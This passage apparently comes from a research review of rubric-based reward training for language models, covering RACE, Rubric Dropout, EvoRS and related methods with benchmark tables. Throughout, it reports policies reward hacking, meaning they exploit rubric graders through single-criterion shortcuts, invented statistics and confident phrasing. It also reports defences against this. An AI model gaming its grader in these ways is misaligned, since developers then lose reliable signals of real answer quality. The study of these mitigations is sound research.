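RACE switches to training the rubric writer when too many groups of answers have high, nearly identical scores for some time, and switches back once the rubrics stop improving. The policy learns nothing from a prompt when all its answers get the same score. The researchers had found that a fixed schedule of 50 steps of answering followed by 50 steps of rubric writing handled this poorly, with identical scores on 27% to 32% of prompts through step 800 and on 44% at step 1,000. With RACE, 24.5% of prompts overall had identical scores.

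To train the writer, the system saves prompts on which the answers differ in content but barely in score. It takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt and rewards a new rubric for separating them:

rubric reward = new score gap / max(old score gap, 0.05), limited to between −1 and 1

If the old gap was 0.02 and a new rubric makes it 0.04, the reward is 0.8. If the new rubric reverses the order of the two answers, the reward is negative.

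The answer that scored higher under the old rubric therefore counts as better. If that answer is worse, the new rubric is rewarded for favoring it more strongly. When the old scores are equal, a fixed rule breaks the tie, and the writer learns to justify an arbitrary choice. Ties may be common, since the system saves prompts whose answers had close scores.

Even so, the policy averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.0 for one trained with fixed rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote using the method from *Rubrics as Rewards*. The benchmarks cover mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge, and mostly have known answers, so the gain can't come from learning what the grader scores highly. More than half of the gain comes from BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. None of the benchmarks tests the open-ended writing for which developers most need rubrics.

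The same comparison includes Skywork-Reward-V2, the newer version of the preference reward model used in the DPO and GRPO studies. Training with it gave an average of only 63.5, so rubrics still did better here. But this is weak evidence about ordinary chat, where preference reward models had done best.

### Training on random subsets of criteria

Developers can also keep a rubric fixed and make it harder to exploit. Yang, Guo and colleagues, who found the large declines under GPT-4o-mini described earlier, proposed a remedy called Rubric Dropout. It ignores a new random selection of 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria at each training step when calculating the reward. Within a step, all answers to a prompt are scored on the same criteria so that their scores remain comparable.

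Randomly ignoring some criteria doesn't change which answers training favours on average, but it makes the signal noisier for answers that depend on a single criterion. Suppose one answer leads its group by 6 points on one criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of six criteria. If every criterion has a 50% chance of being ignored, both leads average 3 points, but the first is either 0 or 6, while the second is between 2 and 4 about 78% of the time. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion is therefore a less reliable way to earn reward than a broadly better answer. The researchers present this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

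The table shows scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which took no part in training. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy | Test | Fixed rubric, best | Fixed rubric, late | 50% dropout, best | 50% dropout, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | HealthBench-Hard | 31.2 | 28.2 | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | ResearchQA | 67.5 | 50.4 | 69.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | HealthBench-Hard | 27.9 | 23.2 | 28.8 | 26.2 |
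| Qwen3-4B | ResearchQA | 63.2 | 41.6 | 63.4 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | HealthBench-Hard | 19.8 | 16.3 | 19.8 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | ResearchQA | 50.3 | 34.4 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

Dropout raised the late score in five of the six rows, by 1.9 to 7.0 points, but had little effect on the best score in most rows. In every row, the best checkpoint with a fixed rubric scored higher than the late average with dropout, so a developer who knew when to stop training would gain more from stopping then than from using dropout. Finding that point requires either a signal such as the self-internalization gap or regular checks by a strong judge such as Claude Sonnet, which cost about 20 times as much as the training grader.

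Rubrics often repeat the same requirement, which weakens random dropout. If three criteria all reward a clear structure, dropping each one with a 50% chance removes all three only 12.5% of the time. The researchers also tried dropping similar criteria together, which further improved the scores from Claude Sonnet. Neither method adds criteria that a rubric is missing.

They compared dropout with POW3R, which does almost the reverse by giving more weight to criteria on which the answers differ most. On HealthBench-Hard, POW3R scored 27.0 late in training, below the 28.2 for no intervention. This result matters for evolving rubrics because DR Tulu also keeps the new criteria with the widest spread of scores. Answers may differ on a criterion because some are better or because some fool the grader.

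### Changing how criteria become a score

In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that revising the criteria alone isn't enough. If an answer contains invented statistics, a new criterion about evidence might lower its score only slightly, whereas a separate penalty could put its score clearly below the others. Every five training steps, an AI agent examines recent answers and their scores. It can propose changes to the criteria, to how the grader scores each criterion, or to how the scores are combined. The system tests each proposal on the same recent answers and keeps the current reward if none improves on it.

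The researchers, mostly at Fudan University, trained Qwen3-4B on writing and role-play with Qwen3.5-27B as the grader. The quality scores below are averages from three other judges. The reward-hacking rate covers patterns the researchers defined in advance. They checked for these patterns without knowing which method produced each answer.

| Reward | Writing quality | Writing, reward hacking | Role-play quality | Role-play, reward hacking |
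|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.9 | 7.7% | 60.9 | 6.1% |
| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 56.5 | 14.7% | 60.0 | 8.5% |
| DR Tulu's method | 56.2 | 11.0% | 59.6 | 9.6% |
| *Open Rubric System* | 56.4 | 10.1% | 58.6 | 8.8% |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 | 5.3% |

On writing, EvoRS gained only half a point over fixed rubrics. On role-play, it gained 5.7 points and was the only method in the table that improved on the untrained model. The role-play score was 61.2 when the agent could change only the criteria, and 60.6 when EvoRS's final reward was used unchanged from the start of training. So most of the gain required changing the scoring as well as the criteria while the policy was learning.

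*ProRubric* (September 2026) uses a simpler repair. It groups small criteria into a few that must be met together, so an answer can't earn points for isolated fragments. A similar change in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria.

*RLR3* (May 2026) uses exact checks for criteria that allow them, as RLCF did with its checking programs. Confident phrasing doesn't affect a program's word count, but few criteria in medicine or creative writing are simple enough to check this way.

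*RubricArmor* attacks and repairs rubrics before training. It reports a 6.6% relative gain on AlpacaEval, as scored by a judge that didn't use the rubrics. That would be about 1.3 points if the starting win rate were 20%.

### Do judges without the rubric agree?

The strongest evidence against fixed rubrics was that judges without the rubric usually preferred the untrained model's medical answers. None of these studies repeated that comparison with revised rubrics and a policy that could already follow instructions. *Chasing the Tail* comes closest, because it used GPT-4.1 to judge medical answers without a rubric. The policy's win rate more than tripled, but it started from a base model and had much more room to improve.

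The human comparison in *RARE* has a similar gap. People preferred revised rubrics to fixed ones, but they didn't compare the trained policy with the untrained model. The independent judges in Rubric Dropout and CoCA used the benchmarks' rubrics, so they could detect the training grader's errors but not faults that those rubrics also leave out.

Results are better for ordinary requests. Rezaei and colleagues raised the AlpacaEval win rate well above the untrained model's, and their new criteria kept a small advantage after a correction for response length. EvoRS also reduced reward hacking below the untrained model's rate, but only for the patterns the researchers had defined.

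### Can a revised rubric add knowledge?

A model writing a rubric can draw on its training, the answers it reads, or outside sources. Rezaei and colleagues tell o3-mini not to use its own knowledge and to base every new criterion on one of the answers. This should keep it from inventing requirements, but it also limits what a model can learn from the rubric. If every answer recommends 780 mEq of sodium bicarbonate, comparing them can't produce a criterion that requires 150 mEq. If one answer does recommend 150, the comparison will reveal the difference, but o3-mini still needs some medical knowledge to decide which dose should earn the points.

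Answers from stronger models can supply what the policy lacks, such as the urgent imaging in *Chasing the Tail*. This works only while a stronger model exists, so it is less useful to a developer training a frontier model.

Shao and colleagues tested whether the rubric writer has to be stronger than the policy. They used Qwen3-8B, the model they had built the policy from, instead of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini to write the new criteria and to grade. After 1,000 steps, the policy's average score had risen by 3.9 points, compared with 5.1 with the GPT models. Most of both gains came from the scientific literature benchmark, where the two versions scored almost the same. On HealthBench, the gain was 1.6 points with Qwen3-8B and 4.1 with the GPT models. A model can apparently write criteria that help an equally strong model learn to search, cite and organise a report, but a stronger writer and grader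 seem to help more when the answer depends on medical knowledge.
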